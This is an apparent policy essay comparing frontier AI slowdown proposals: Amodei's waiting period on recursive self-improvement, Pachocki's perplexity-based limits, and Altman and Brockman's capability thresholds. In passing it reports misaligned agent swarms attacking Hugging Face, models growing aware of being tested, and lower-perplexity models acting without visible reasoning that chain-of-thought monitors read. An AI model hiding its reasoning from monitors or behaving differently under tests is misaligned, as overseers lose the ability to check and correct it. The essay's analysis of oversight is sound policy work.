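OpenAI's experience suggests that the right moment to slow down would be hard to recognise. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear when, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The company had given its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year before one model, after an upgrade, began answering long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them, which could make the tests less reliable.

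Any test will also make mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that four safe models precede a dangerous one. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has a 20% chance of missing the dangerous model and a 34% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A more sensitive test that catches 95% but wrongly flags 30% cuts the chance of a miss to 5% but raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 76%. Each false alarm causes a needless pause and may lead people to take the next warning less seriously. A sensitive test is easier to justify if the slowdown it triggers is short and easy to lift.

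In August, OpenAI acted on two signs, the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. An attack is hard to dispute but comes after people have lost control of a model, while a company under pressure can more easily explain away a test result, which comes earlier. It is encouraging that OpenAI acted before confirming Astra's classification, although by then it also had an attack to explain.

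### Amodei's speed limit

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said pacing would let companies keep training models, but they would take enough time to align and protect them, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

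The first step in Amodei's plan was for every frontier company to give a team of embedded outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

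In November Amodei outlined a law based on part of this, which would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess a new model's risks when they started training it, when they started using it internally, and before they released it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop a model that passed a set capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers these thresholds to caps on compute, but he proposed no values and would let a qualified agency set them.

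The most specific part of the outline is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

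The comparison is apt, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that the research for the next model would take 120 days with the old model, and that the new one makes this work s times as fast. During a wait of w days the company carries on with the old model, then switches, so the research takes

w + (120 − w) / s days.

| How much the new model speeds up research | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
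|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 80 days | 85 days | 100 days | 110 days |
| 3 times | 40 days | 49 days | 80 days | 100 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

Even a 90-day wait adds only a month when the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, but it makes the research take nearly eight times as long when the model makes it ten times as fast. The rule would therefore slow companies only a little until AI did most of the research, and a great deal after that.

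Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes it as a trial during which the company may still use a new model for safety and security research, once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six waits would add only 84 days, even if Anthropic did no research during them.

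With the assumptions in the table, six 14-day waits would add four to 11 weeks. The legal version would add four to 16 months. Waits of 90 days would add a year only if AI made research slightly more than three times as fast, and waits of 68 days only if AI made it ten times as fast. To get the year or two that Amodei says researchers could use, regulators would probably have to extend the waits or block some training runs.

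A company could get around the wait by describing capability research as safety research, or by using an unfinished version of a new model if the law didn't cover those. Somebody inside the company would have to notice, so the speed limit would depend heavily on the embedded evaluators.

### Pachocki's measure

Amodei left his capability thresholds blank, but Pachocki has proposed a way to measure them. He has been thinking about a slowdown since at least September. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalled that early results with reasoning models in 2023 had convinced him he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reported that he wanted voluntary slowdowns by the leading laboratories to become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards. He also called for mandatory rules, according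 to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and perplexity measures how well it does so. OpenAI reports the logarithm:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

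A lower score means better predictions. The table lists OpenAI's scores, as Free Press Journal reports them, and the typical probability each implies, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning |
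| 0.76 | 47% | A model produced groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects major new abilities in the bottom range. He does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. He also warns that AI could bring many rapid advances in training "as soon as 2027". AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts that this work could keep up.

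He therefore proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misconduct. This pause would last until researchers had solved a stated problem, and would become a ban if they never did, whereas a pause with a fixed end date can end before anyone has learned anything. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* noted that he did not say where the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

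Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a measure, which is that it should also reflect improvements in algorithms. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking for himself and not for METR, preferred perplexity largely for this reason.

It misses other kinds of progress, however. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and was much more capable, yet Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between their scores. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length, neither of which lowers perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that improvement. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledged this problem and the difficulty of comparing companies that use different data. He suggested using other measurements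 too but has not specified them.

Companies also split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first scores 0.80 per token, both have a total of 800, but the second scores 800/1,300, or 0.62, per token. The second model therefore appears to have passed Pachocki's window already. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explained that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. OpenAI's proposed rule would then restrain its main rival first. Scoring per character instead of per token would fix this, though the companies would still need a common test passage that none of them had used in training.

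*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results suggesting that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then see less of what they do. This gives some support for tying a limit on perplexity to progress in monitoring. It is also a reason to worry now that both OpenAI and Anthropic publish their perplexity scores, because companies might start competing to lower them.

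### Altman and Brockman's statement

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the same approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. More ambitiously, they also proposed limiting how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if developers can align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control systems far beyond their understanding. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they would set the thresholds using perplexity and other tests, and decide whether to pass the first one based mainly on how well people can monitor the models.

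Pachocki's limit would lift once researchers reached a technical milestone. Altman and Brockman's would continue after that, because they do not consider better alignment enough. Altman said that the limits could rise as people became more confident in safety measures and as human abilities grew, and that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be. He did not say how society would decide this, and called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the statement as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That reading is too harsh if developers must pass a published test before a limit rises, but Altman and Brockman have not yet offered one.

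| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own wait | Pachocki's limits | Altman and Brockman's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A much more capable model, or one whose safeguards lag behind its abilities | A new model that advances the frontier | An agreed score on perplexity and other measures | Successive capability thresholds |
| Who decides | A qualified agency | Anthropic | Developers together | Developers at first, society later |
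| Who is bound | Frontier companies under the law | Anthropic | Developers that commit | Developers that commit |
| What may continue | Safety work with the new model, and all work with older ones during the wait | The same | Development short of the limit | Development short of the limit |
| What ends it | 60 to 90 days unless extended, or adequate safeguards | 14 days | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Proof of safeguards, greater confidence and greater human abilities |

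### Whether outsiders could trust it

Anthropic's 14-day wait is as hard for outsiders to confirm as its training delay. Embedded evaluators could help a great deal, because they could see when training starts and which models researchers are using. They could also check published perplexity scores, which for now the companies report themselves. But both Anthropic and OpenAI have held back some of the access they promised, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave, a choice that Amodei's proposed law would remove.

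The same law relies on written risk assessments, which Mowshowitz thinks an unwilling company could easily turn into a formality. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own, and he concludes that it would write one report for the law and another "for real" if necessary. He supports the assessments and the outside tests but wants Amodei to explain what would force companies to take them seriously. The power to block training might do that, if an agency were willing to use it against a large company on evidence that experts disputed.

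That power worries other critics. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. The complaint is fair, because an administration could use such a power to punish a company it disliked or protect one it favoured. Amodei wants regulators to follow clear procedures, according to Mynavi News, and he points to aviation and medicine, where officials already decide whether companies may sell their products. A court could review an agency's decisions, and the law could let officials block only models that cross a published threshold. But a narrower power would be less useful against abilities that nobody had thought to test for. The waiting period is harder to abuse because it would apply to every frontier company automatically and then expire, provided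 officials could not extend it indefinitely.

### Who would gain, and who is left out

Le Pogam also argued that rules for companies with many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut out competitors. Amodei's law would exempt smaller developers, so at first only the leading companies would pay to comply. A challenger would have to comply only once it reached the frontier, although it would then have fewer lawyers and less revenue than the leaders. Setting the same capability limit for every company would also hurt the leader most, because the others could keep advancing until they reached it. The leaders could probably gain an unfair advantage most easily through how they define the measurements, as the token example shows.

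None of the proposals would automatically bind China. Amodei and Mowshowitz answer that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it is ahead, and can slow China in other ways. They support three bills to tighten controls on AI chips. Amodei estimates that if American companies stopped at a limit, Chinese developers would reach it six to twelve months later, or later still if they depend on copying American models. American researchers would have roughly that long to reach Pachocki's milestone. After that, the companies would have to pass the limit anyway or give up their lead, unless the two governments had reached an agreement.

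American companies may not all join either. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed pacing in September. According to Freedom Bunker, a Google manager said that same month that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei's version of pacing allows releases, so this does not prove that Google ignored it, but it does show that people who endorse pacing commit themselves to very little.

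Häggström thinks that slowing down would not make the work safe. He compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe choice is to stop. After reading the November essay, he revised the 50 to 85. *Futurism* was equally sceptical of OpenAI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wished that someone could do something about it, implying that Altman could. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* observed that both companies had kept releasing frontier models since September, on the grounds that they planned to slow this work rather than halt it.

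Supporters can answer that slowing down now gives more time to prepare the means of stopping later. Evaluators, tests and legal powers would all make it easier to stop, and many of the people building them would never have agreed to stop now. But preparation becomes an excuse for not stopping if nobody specifies what would trigger a stop. If a developer named a threshold in advance, such as a log-perplexity of 0.70, outsiders could check whether it kept its word. No leading developer has done so. Mowshowitz also repeats Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it. If he would not, he would have little interest in the ability to stop together except as a means of slowing down.

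### What governments have done

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted a waiting period for recursive self-improvement or a limit like Pachocki's. The White House Accord comes closest to Amodei's first step, because the companies that signed it agreed to bring in independent auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary. The EU's AI Office can restrict access to a dangerous model within the EU, but no law requires it to do so at an agreed level of capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body able to slow frontier development, but nobody has set one up.

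Amodei welcomed the channel for reporting AI incidents that the US and China agreed on in September. A report could one day lead both countries to slow down together, but neither has promised to do so. The US Commerce Department's tighter chip controls also match what he asked for, though his essays may or may not have influenced them. So far, the US government has acted mainly on the parts of his plan that restrain China or provide information, and has let American companies set their own pace.

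Amodei's outline is also far from becoming law. Congress would have to write a bill and give an agency the power to enforce it, and the agency would then have to hire testers and choose thresholds. Companies could agree on a first limit sooner, if competition law allowed it. The signatories of the Accord already plan regular meetings on shared standards, and Altman has suggested that they discuss perplexity. Any limit they chose would bind only companies that accepted it, and no Chinese developer has signed the Accord.
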